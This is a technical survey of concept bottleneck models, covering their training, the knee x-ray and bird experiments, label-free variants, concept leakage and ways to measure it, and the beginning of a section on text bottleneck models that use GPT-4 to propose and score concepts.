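# Concept bottleneck models, from image classifiers to large language models

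## How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that computes its output in two steps. It first converts its input, such as an x-ray, into scores for a set of concepts, which are properties that people can name and recognise. It then computes its output only from those scores. The layer that holds the scores is called the concept bottleneck. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and motivated the design by asking whether a model that predicts severe arthritis from a knee x-ray would still do so if it had found no bone spur. An ordinary image classifier gives no direct way to answer this, because it maps pixels straight to a grade and has no single internal value that stands for "bone spur". In a concept bottleneck model, a radiologist can find that value, set it to zero and let the model recompute the grade.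 Changing a concept value by hand is called an intervention.

Researchers had used the two-step idea since at least 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but end-to-end neural networks soon beat those systems on accuracy. In 2020, Koh and colleagues showed how to build the bottleneck into a modern network and measured what happens when someone edits the concept values.

### Two maps and two losses

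Let $x$ be the input, $c$ the list of its $k$ true concept values, and $y$ the correct output. The concept predictor $g$ estimates the concept values from the input, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The output predictor $f$ maps those estimates to the final prediction, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. The whole model is $f(g(x))$, so $f$ uses information about $x$ only through $\hat{c}$. To turn an existing network into a concept bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to $k$ units, one for each concept, and add a penalty for differences between each unit's output and the true value of its concept.

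Training uses two losses. The concept loss $L_C$ measures how far each estimated concept value is from its label, and the output loss $L_Y$ measures how far the final prediction is from the correct answer. Every training example must include concept labels as well as the correct answer. After training, the model needs only the input.

The following example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. A knee model has three concepts and a linear output predictor, which multiplies each concept value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Severity runs from 0 to 3.

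| Concept | Value | Weight | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spur | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 0.00 |
| Narrowed joint space | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Hardened bone | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Constant term | | | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Severity score** | | | **2.68** | **1.60** |

The model's score for this knee is close to grade 3. A radiologist decides that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image and changes its value from 0.9 to 0. The score drops by 1.08, the amount that concept had contributed. The knee is now nearer to grade 2, so the answer to the opening question is no for this knee.

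### Three ways to train it

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the model. In one, called independent training, the concept predictor learns from inputs and their concept labels, and the output predictor learns separately from the true concept labels and the correct outputs. The output predictor receives the concept predictor's estimates only when the model is in use.

Sequential training starts with the same concept predictor, freezes it, and trains the output predictor on its estimates for the training inputs. This lets the output predictor adjust to the concept predictor's consistent errors. For instance, if genuine bone spurs tend to score only 0.6, training can give that concept a larger weight to compensate.

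Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising a weighted sum over all training examples $i$ and concepts $j$:

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily concept errors count. When it is zero, training does not use the concept labels, and the result is a black-box model, meaning a comparable network without a concept bottleneck. As $\lambda$ grows very large, joint training approaches the sequential regime. At values in between, training can shift the concept values to reduce the output error. This can cause concept leakage, where a concept value carries information beyond the concept it is named for.

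### The x-ray and bird experiments

The x-ray data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at risk of it. The dataset had 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each observation being one knee at one visit. The models predicted a standard severity grade, which Koh and colleagues reduced to four levels by merging the lowest two. The ten concepts described bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowed joint space at different places in the knee. The task suits a concept bottleneck model because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade.

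The standard bird dataset, CUB, held 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. A single crowdworker had labelled each photograph, and workers often disagreed over distinctions such as red versus reddish-brown, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings".

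The results below are errors on held-out images, so lower is better. The x-ray column gives the root-mean-square error in grades. The last column comes from a separate test with changed backgrounds.

| Model | X-ray error | Bird species error | Bird error, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
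| Black-box model | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on x-rays, and the sequential model matched the black-box model with about a quarter of the training data. On birds, the bottleneck reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points under joint training and by more than six points under the other two training regimes.

Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the x-ray result, worked out for a simplified case in which every relation is linear. Let $d$ be the number of input dimensions, and let $r$ be the noise in the concepts divided by the noise in the output, both measured as variances. Call a model's error above that of the best possible predictor its excess error. With unlimited data, the excess error of an independently trained bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

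$$\frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}.$$

This bound is small when there are far fewer concepts than input dimensions and the concepts are less noisy than the output. With one concept per hundred input dimensions and an output four times as noisy as the concepts, it is about a fifth. Real networks are not linear regressions, so the bound is a rough guide to when a bottleneck might help and provides little information about the size of the benefit.

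Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer to map concepts to species for the birds, but a small three-layer network for the x-rays. Later papers often describe the original design as having a linear output predictor, which is true only of the bird model. The simple arithmetic of the worked example does not apply to the x-ray model, because the effect of removing a bone spur depends on the other nine values. When Koh and colleagues tried a linear layer on the x-rays, accuracy before any correction stayed about the same, but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

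The experiments simulated an expert's corrections by replacing estimated concept values with the dataset's labels. On x-rays, correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training had slightly higher error than the other regimes before any corrections, but the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct. This is consistent with its output predictor having learned from true concept values. An output predictor trained sequentially may have adjusted to bone spurs scoring 0.6, and may overreact when a radiologist enters a 1.

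The weight on the concept loss, $\lambda$, also affected whether correcting concepts helped. In a joint x-ray model with $\lambda$ at 0.01, the concept values were so poorly aligned with the labels that correcting them slightly increased the model's error.

Interventions on the bird models were more complicated. The sequential and joint versions pass raw scores to the output predictor, and no fixed score means that an attribute is present. Koh and colleagues therefore set a corrected score to the 95th percentile of its training values if the attribute was present and to the 5th if it was absent. They also corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they corrected several such groups. They call these results optimistic because the simulated expert never errs and all birds of a species share the same labels.

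For the background test, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto other scenes. Each species appeared against one kind of scene during training and a different kind at test time. The black-box model misidentified the species 62.7% of the time, and the bottleneck models about 48 to 50% of the time. An attribute such as a black wing belongs to many species, so it appears against many backgrounds in training, which makes the background a less reliable clue to it. An error rate near 50% is still high, and Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to give the same protection.

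The bird figures are now less convincing than the x-ray figures. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the majority-vote labels with the original labels for each photograph and found that they agree only about 82% of the time. The majority-vote labels mark a leg colour as present even when the legs are hidden. They also give each species a fixed pattern of attributes, so a model that recognises the species by any means can score perfectly on the concepts. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original per-photograph labels alone, the best one named the right species 37.5% of the time, against roughly 76% for Koh and colleagues' independent model. That 37.5% is not a hard ceiling, because the labels are noisy and a photograph holds finer evidence than a yes or no. But the gap is too wide for the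 bird accuracies to prove that the models worked from visible attributes.

### Getting concepts without hand labelling

The practical obstacle was the labelling. The bird collection has roughly 5,900 training photographs, and labelling each one for 112 concepts requires about 660,000 judgements. Most image datasets have no concept labels. Two methods presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023 were designed to remove the need for this labelling.

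In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) start with a trained network and keep its weights fixed. For each concept, they collect 50 images that show it and 50 that do not, from any dataset with suitable labels. They train a linear classifier to separate the two groups using the network's internal features, and the direction it finds becomes the concept's vector. The concept value of a new image is the length of its features along that vector. A sparse linear output predictor, with most weights at or near zero, then maps concept values to classes.

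Yuksekgonul and colleagues also describe a method that needs no labelled images. CLIP, a model trained to place pictures and their captions in a shared space, can turn the word "stripes" into a vector. They drew their word lists from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday relations such as "a cat has whiskers".

On the bird data, a conventional concept bottleneck model on the same frozen network needed about 20 times as many annotations to match their accuracy. With full labels, it reached 62.9%, compared with their 58.8%. For skin lesions, models using eight borrowed medical concepts were tested on two datasets with a ranking measure where 1 is perfect. They nearly matched the original network on one, scoring 0.947 to its 0.963, and scored 0.736 to its 0.821 on the other.

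On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 everyday classes, using the borrowed concepts reduced accuracy from 70.1% to 52.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspected that their 170 concepts were too few to tell similar classes apart, and they worried that nobody would use an interpretable model that performed so much worse. So after fitting and freezing the concept part, they trained another linear predictor directly on the network's features and added its output to that of the concept part. This raised accuracy to 68.0%. The second predictor is an early example of an unlabelled channel, a part of the model that carries information the named concepts do not cover.

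Adding a second path around the bottleneck makes edits to the model less effective, though they still improve accuracy. In one experiment, a class such as "table" always appeared with a dog in training and without one at test time. In the version with concepts only, removing the weight from "dog" to "table" and rescaling the remaining weights raised accuracy by an average of 9.3 points over ten such cases. With the second path, the gain was 5.8 points, presumably because information about dogs still reached the output through that path. When 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove, the gains were much closer, at 9.9 points with concepts only and 9.4 with the second path.

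Label-free CBM, where CBM stands for concept bottleneck model, automates the list of concepts as well. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that the CLIP route of the post-hoc method works only if the frozen network is CLIP's own image encoder. Their method accepts any network and has four steps:

1. They prompt GPT-3, a language model of the time, for the important features of each class, the things usually seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters then delete phrases that are too long, too close to a class name, near-duplicates of one another or absent from the training images.
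2. They run the training images through both the frozen network and CLIP, and record how strongly CLIP matches each image to each phrase.
3. They train a linear layer on the network's features so that each unit rises and falls with CLIP's score for one phrase. The training objective gives extra weight to the strongest matches, and any unit that still tracks its phrase poorly is dropped.
4. They fit a sparse linear output predictor with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

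This produced the first concept bottleneck model at the scale of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The model had 4,505 concepts. The table compares both methods' accuracies with those of the original networks.

| Dataset | Black-box model | Post-hoc, labelled concepts | Post-hoc, CLIP concepts | Post-hoc, labelled concepts and second path | Label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
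| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% | 68.0% | 65.1% |
| CUB birds | 61.2% / 76.7% | 58.8% | – | 61.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48.6% | – | – | – | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | – | – | – | 72.0% |

The two results in the bird row are hard to compare directly because the teams report different baseline accuracies. Both name the same public network as their starting point, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured it at 61.2% and Oikarinen and colleagues at 76.7%. Each method lost about 2.4 points from its own baseline, although Oikarinen and colleagues present their result as a large improvement over the post-hoc method. Their advantage on CIFAR-100 is real, since the baselines agree there.

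The ImageNet model did allow interventions. It misclassified one image as "poke bonnet", a kind of hat, and setting the value of the concept "a hat" to zero changed the prediction to the correct answer, "strainer". Oikarinen and colleagues advise against the method for specialised fields such as medicine, where CLIP is weak and expert labels may exist.

### What has replaced these methods

Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, partly because work from 2026 undermined the way their success was measured. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) note that if a linear layer $W_c$ produces the concept values from the features $h(x)$ and a linear layer $W_F$ produces the output from those values, the model computes $W_F W_c\, h(x)$, where $W_F W_c$ is a single matrix. With enough concepts, the model can therefore do whatever a linear classifier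 on the same features can do, regardless of what the concepts are called. A linear model of this type scored above 85% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with random strings of letters as its concepts.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) reports a similar result on the full ImageNet. With 1,000 concepts on 512 features, the post-hoc method and a set of random concepts both came within 0.25% of a plain linear classifier.

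*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether the real concepts are wrong, which high accuracy with meaningless concepts does not show. It used synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes, where the true concepts are known. A label-free model trained on CLIP's scores classified 99% of the images correctly, but its concept accuracy was only 56%. Replacing its output predictor with the correct rule from concepts to classes lowered classification accuracy to 54%, so the learned predictor had been making up for wrong concept values. CLIP learned from photographs, which are very different from simple shapes on a white background, so the failure may be milder on natural images. Task accuracy would not reveal it there either.

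Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step inside the concept predictor, which stops the two layers from collapsing into one. With this change, irrelevant concepts lower accuracy by about 25 points on the 100-class subset. Tapli and colleagues also train the output predictor to imitate a plain linear classifier. With relevant concepts, their model reached 85.5% on the subset, compared with 91.3% for the linear classifier. On Places365, it reached 35.4%, compared with 47.3%. A different source of concept scores narrowed the gap on the subset to about one point, so the loss in accuracy depends heavily on that source. On the full ImageNet, their best model reached 81.6%, but it used a much stronger image encoder than Label-free CBM had in 2023. They leave open whether imitating the linear classifier brings leakage back.

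Other successors remove the need for CLIP or for a list of concepts written in advance. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) converts frozen image classifiers into concept bottleneck models without CLIP or concept labels, and reports better accuracy than CLIP-based models across more than 40 classifiers. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from what the network has already learned and uses a multimodal language model to describe them.

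*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the features of a frozen model into a large pool of unnamed patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. It then selects patterns from this pool to use as concepts, with the goal of reproducing the output of a black-box classifier on the same features. Each round adds the pattern that best accounts for the part of that output the current selection doesn't reproduce. Across six image and two text datasets, the method stayed close to the classifier's accuracy with about a tenth as many concepts as comparable methods.

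The patterns are named last, when only a few dozen remain. Stammer and colleagues propose that software suggest each name and test it on altered images, and that a person then check the result. Label-free CBM started with a phrase and trained a unit to match it. This method names a unit that already exists, so the name may not fit.

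## Concept leakage and the attempts to prevent it

A concept value leaks when it helps to predict the output in a way that the concept's true label could not. Let $c$ be the true concept labels, $\hat{c}$ the values the model computes and $y$ the correct output. There is leakage when

$$I(y;\, \hat{c} \mid c) > 0.$$

The left side is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much the model's concept values reduce uncertainty about the output when every true concept label is already known. This extra information does harm once the output predictor learns to use it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that raises its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its value for "young".

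Two other faults are easy to confuse with leakage. A concept predictor can be wrong, such as when it gives "black wings" a value of 0.1 for a crow. It can also reach the right value from the wrong part of the image, such as by inferring wing colour from the head. A leaking value can be correct and come from the right pixels, so checking concept accuracy may not reveal the leakage.

### A worked case

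In a hypothetical dataset with equal numbers of crows and ravens, a model has one concept, "black wings". The true label is yes for every bird, so a model limited to that label can't distinguish crows from ravens with more than 50% accuracy.

Suppose joint training produces a concept predictor that outputs 0.9 for crows and 0.6 for ravens. Both values are above 0.5 and count as yes, so concept accuracy is 100%. The output predictor computes a score for "crow", $s = 20(\hat{c} - 0.75)$, and converts it to a probability.

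| Bird | Concept value | Score for "crow" | Probability of "crow" | Probability after an expert enters 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 0.9 | +3 | 95% | 99% |
| Raven | 0.6 | −3 | 5% | 99% |

The model names every bird correctly. An expert looks at a raven, confirms that its wings are black and sets the value for black wings to 1. The score rises from −3 to +5 and the answer changes to "crow". If the expert does this for every bird, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though every correction is true, because the intervention overwrites the only number that encoded the species.

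Joint training can favor this code because it can lower the total loss. Compared with giving every bird 0.9, lowering the ravens to 0.6 adds about 0.20 per bird to the concept loss and takes about 0.64 off the output loss. The total loss therefore falls whenever $\lambda$, the weight on the concept loss, is below about 3. A smaller gap between the two values would also lower the total loss if the output predictor used larger weights, so a higher $\lambda$ narrows the gap but doesn't stop training from favoring one.

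### The evidence from 2021

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, retrained the knee x-ray model with only one of its ten concepts at a time. For comparison, an output predictor given that concept's true value had an error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with the same single concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, barely worse than the 0.42 they reached with all ten. The true value of a single concept does not predict the grade that accurately, so the value these models predicted for it must have carried information beyond the concept's label. Independent and sequential training gave errors of 0.56 to 0.79, close to those obtained with the true values.

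That suggested joint training was the cause. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, then found leakage without it. They took a standard collection of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and every 5, and trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones. Its two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both were false for every remaining image, so a model given the true concept labels could only guess, with 50% accuracy. They trained the concept predictor first and froze it, so the odd-or-even task couldn't influence it. An output predictor trained on its values still reached 69% accuracy.

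Their explanation is that a value between 0 and 1 reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it contains some information about the image's general appearance. The value for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

In a second experiment, the concepts were meaningless. Each concept divided the space of pixel values in two with a random plane, and its label recorded which side an image fell on. The task was again to classify digits as odd or even, using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

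| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no labels | Accuracy from graded values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that read the pixels directly scored 99%. The gap between the two columns is leakage. The rise in the yes-or-no column doesn't count as leakage under the definition above, since a meaningless label can still correlate with the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues take the rise as a warning that yes-or-no values can also carry more information than intended.

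In their third experiment, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. The true labels of those two allow at most 75% accuracy, because the third quantity decides the answer whenever the first two disagree. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%. They also tried adding an unlabelled unit, but across repeated runs it did not reliably represent the missing quantity, and the two named values still contained information about it.

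### Where in the image a concept comes from

Margeloiu and colleagues also checked whether models predicted concepts from the wrong part of the input. They used saliency methods, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects a chosen output. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the entire bird. For "leg colour", none of the three methods highlighted the leg. Independently trained models had the same problem, so training on the species task cannot be the only cause. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar maps from a different method, which often marked the bird's eye as important. It also reports that models could predict a body part's attributes when that part was not visible.

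These maps are weak evidence on their own. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may be ill-suited to concept bottlenecks. The main saliency method they use compares the photograph with a baseline image of random noise, and a different baseline can give a different map. Nobody has an independent record of which pixels the network used, so an odd map may come from a flaw in the method.

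Margeloiu and colleagues note that all training photographs of a species have the same concept labels, so a photograph can be labelled with a leg colour even when the legs are hidden. A concept predictor trained on such labels would probably use the whole bird to predict leg colour.

### Yes-or-no values and independent training

The most direct remedy for leakage is to round each concept value to yes or no before it reaches the output predictor. In the worked case, 0.9 and 0.6 both become 1, so the bottleneck no longer encodes the species and the accuracy is lost. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial datasets whose concepts carry no information about the answer. Graded values gave high accuracy, and rounding lowered it to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts.

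Independent training does not alter the concept values, so they may still carry extra information. But the output predictor is trained only on true concept labels, so it cannot learn to use the difference between values such as 0.6 and 0.9. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only one of the three regimes that works as intended. On the bird data, it is about four points less accurate than joint training.

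In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) try to recover the accuracy that models lose when concepts are limited to yes-or-no values. They identify two reasons for the loss and propose a change to address each.

The first reason is that a standard concept predictor scores each concept separately, so rounding can produce impossible combinations such as fur together with scales. Their predictor instead predicts the concepts in sequence, each from the input and the answers before it. To classify an input, the model draws 200 complete sets of yes-or-no answers and averages the outputs they produce. After an intervention it reweights these sets, so correcting a late concept also changes the estimates of earlier ones.

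They tested this on the birds and on hospital records, where the model uses 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", to estimate a warning score from 0 to 15. In the table, "concepts" is the share of cases in which the model predicted every concept correctly.

| Model | Hospital, concepts | Hospital, score | Birds, concepts | Birds, species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded values, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
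| Graded values, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Graded values, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Yes-or-no values | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes-or-no values, in sequence | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the model got all the concepts right for one bird in a thousand and still named the species 82% of the time. Predicting in sequence nearly closes the accuracy gap on birds and removes it on the hospital data. The bird comparison is not quite fair, though, because the yes-or-no models had a two-layer output predictor and the graded models had a linear layer. The 81.4% figure also needs careful interpretation because all birds of a species share the same labels. Getting all 112 concepts right is therefore almost the same task as naming the species, and the two figures are nearly equal.

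The second reason is that the named concepts may not contain enough information. Havasi and colleagues address this by adding an unlabelled channel of yes-or-no units, 20 for the hospital data and 100 for the birds. A small network estimates these units from the named concepts alone, so a user can switch the channel off and get an output that depends only on the named concepts. When they trained on part of the concept list, the model with the channel on was as accurate as a leaking joint model. Interventions were about as effective as with the full list, though with only one or two groups of concepts they were somewhat weaker on the bird data.

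The extra computation makes training slower. In the reported timings, training on the bird data took about five times as long with sequential prediction as with a standard bottleneck. On the hospital data, training with both sequential prediction and the channel took about nineteen times as long.

### Concept Embedding Models

Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, went the other way and gave each concept more room. From each input, the network computes two vectors per concept, $v^+$ for present and $v^-$ for absent, along with a probability $p$ that the concept is present. The output predictor receives the mixture

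$$p\,v^{+} + (1-p)\,v^{-}.$$

An intervention selects one of the vectors by setting $p$ to 1 or 0. Training randomly replaces the model's own $p$ with the true label, so that the output predictor learns to handle corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero report that accuracy matches or beats that of networks without concepts, and that interventions improve it more than in a standard bottleneck.

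Both can be true while leakage remains, as with the crow and the raven. The network computes $v^+$ from the photograph, so the "black wings: yes" vector for a raven can differ from the one for a crow. An expert who sets $p$ to 1 selects a vector that still encodes the species. The correction no longer destroys the leaked information, but a person reading the concept scores still cannot see it.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found that these vectors clustered by the correct output. They also point to an experiment in the original work in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts barely changed accuracy. Putting more weight on the concept labels increased the unwanted information each vector held about the other concepts. They conclude that the design may be unsuitable for high-risk uses.

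### Why accuracy with many concepts proves little

As *Concept Flow Models* reported for ImageNet, enough random concepts can nearly match a plain linear classifier. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a bound for the common case of two linear layers on top of a frozen network. Take $k$ random concepts computed from $d$ features, and any linear classifier on those features with weights $w$. The best output predictor on the random concepts reproduces that classifier's score with an expected squared error of at most

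$$v_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d,$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. Once there are as many concepts as features, the error is zero.

They therefore propose comparing models at a fixed Number of Effective Concepts, or NEC. This is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. For $C$ classes and output weights $W$,

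$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{W_{ij} \neq 0\}.$$

The paper's own model, VLG-CBM, takes its concept labels from an object detector and keeps a concept only if the detector can draw a box around it in at least one training image. The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5.

| Dataset and frozen network | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
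| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CUB birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

Under the limit, random concepts perform poorly in the first four rows. In the last row, however, they beat Label-free CBM by 15 points and come within seven points of VLG-CBM. This is probably because the network's features already separate the species well, and the output predictor can choose the most useful five of 512 random mixtures for each species. An accuracy figure at NEC 5 therefore means little without the random baseline for comparison.

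A low NEC makes explanations more faithful, because many tools display only the five largest contributions to a decision. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per bird species, 49% of Label-free CBM's decisions changed, compared with 0.12% of their own model's. But the limit only restricts how many values the output predictor uses, and each of those values can still leak, as the single value in the one-concept x-ray models did.

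### Measuring leakage directly

Parisini and colleagues propose a score for each concept, the concepts-task leakage score:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i;\, y) - I(c_i;\, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

The first term in the numerator is the information that the model's value for concept $i$ gives about the output, and the second is the information from the concept's true label. $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the output, so the score lies between 0 and 1. In the worked case, the model's value completely determines the species and the true label gives no information about it, so the score is 1. A model's overall score is the average over its concepts.

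The leakage score was tested against the damage leakage does to interventions. This damage was measured by replacing all of a model's concept values with the true labels and recording how far its accuracy fell below that of an output predictor trained on true labels. The correlation between the score and the damage ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets and was statistically significant on all of them. An earlier measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, had correlations from −0.06 to 0.82 and was clearly positive for yes-or-no models that cannot leak.

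Two models that classified simple 3D shapes show why such a measure is useful. Both had perfect concept and task accuracy, but when given the true concept values, one kept its perfect task accuracy and the other fell to about 33%. The leakage scores distinguished the two before any intervention.

Parisini and colleagues then used the score to look for causes. Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose but levelled off above zero. An incomplete list of concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and a linear output predictor on a non-linear task increased it in 7 of 9. Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities, which suggests that a concept value leaks more when it can carry more information than its label needs.

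Because the score is computed for each concept separately, it can miss information encoded across several values. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the quantity given at the start of this section, which covers all the concepts together. They train one classifier on the true labels and another on the true labels plus the model's values, then take the difference in their losses. On synthetic data, the estimate mostly tracked the leakage they had built in, but it was sometimes negative, which the real quantity cannot be.

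A low leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which reports a single training run per design, an ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, a Concept Embedding Model 0.098, and a design called ECBM 0.002. ECBM scored low only because it predicts the output from the image instead of from its concepts, so the information it uses bypasses the bottleneck and does not show up in the concept values.

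### Penalising leakage, or accepting it

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires each value to predict its concept but doesn't limit what else the value encodes, so a value that encoded the entire image would satisfy it. To prevent this, they add a third loss that pulls each yes-or-no concept's value towards a fixed target, +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. This would push the values for the crow and the raven together.

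They tested it by withholding some properties that matter for the task and measuring how much information about them the concept values still contained. Below, "leaked" means the share of uncertainty about those properties that the concept values removed, beyond what the true concept labels explain.

| Model | 3D shapes, leaked | 3D shapes, accuracy | CIFAR-10, leaked | CIFAR-10, accuracy | Birds, leaked | Birds, accuracy |
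|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept Embedding Model | 15.8% | 100% | 27.2% | 73.1% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Weak penalty | 2.5% | 100% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On the artificial shapes, the strong penalty removed the leakage, but accuracy collapsed because the remaining concepts contain little information about the answer. The weak penalty left only 2.5% leakage and accuracy stayed perfect, so a small leak can be enough to solve a whole task. The penalty had much less effect on photographs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely is still difficult on varied data.

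*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage should stay, because real concept lists are usually incomplete and a model that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if it supplies information missing from the list and is stored where interventions do not overwrite it. To encourage this, the paper's training loss includes a term that measures the output error after the value of every listed concept is replaced with its true label.

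The test used 22 bird concepts and 500 unlabelled units. With the new term, the model reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck with the same 22 concepts. It predicted the concepts about as well as the independent model and gained more from corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts it weighted most heavily for each species were also in the independent model's top five. Two independent models with different random starts shared 4.5, while the model trained without the new term shared 2.0 with the independent model.

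This is good evidence that a model can leak and still respond to corrections, but weaker evidence that a person can understand its decisions. The largest weights may belong to named concepts while hundreds of smaller ones decide the outcome, as Srivastava and colleagues found when they deleted the smaller weights of Label-free CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free bottleneck with an incomplete concept list cannot fully explain the task either, and that a partial explanation with high accuracy is the better choice. Parisini and colleagues instead advise against using a concept-based model for a dataset whose concepts are insufficient and cannot be extended.

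## Concept bottlenecks in text classifiers and text generators

Labelling concepts is easier for text than for images in that a language model can read a restaurant review and answer a question about it, such as what the reviewer thought of the menu. Two methods from 2023 used OpenAI's models to both propose and score concepts.

### Concepts scored by a language model

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Text Bottleneck Models, which start with no concepts and add up to 30. To find a new concept, the method collects texts that have different labels but the same scores on the current concepts. It gives these texts to GPT-4, which proposes a concept that would tell them apart. For example, if the current concepts are "atmosphere" and "food quality", a three-star review that praises both but complains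 about a short menu gets the same scores as a five-star review that praises everything, so GPT-4 might propose "menu variety". Each concept comes with a question, a set of allowed answers and a guide to choosing among them. The method keeps the concept only if it improves predictions on a sample of the training texts.

GPT-4 also scores each text by answering each concept's question and quoting the passage that supports its answer. A positive answer counts as +1, a negative one as −1, and anything else as 0. A linear output predictor then turns these scores into a label.

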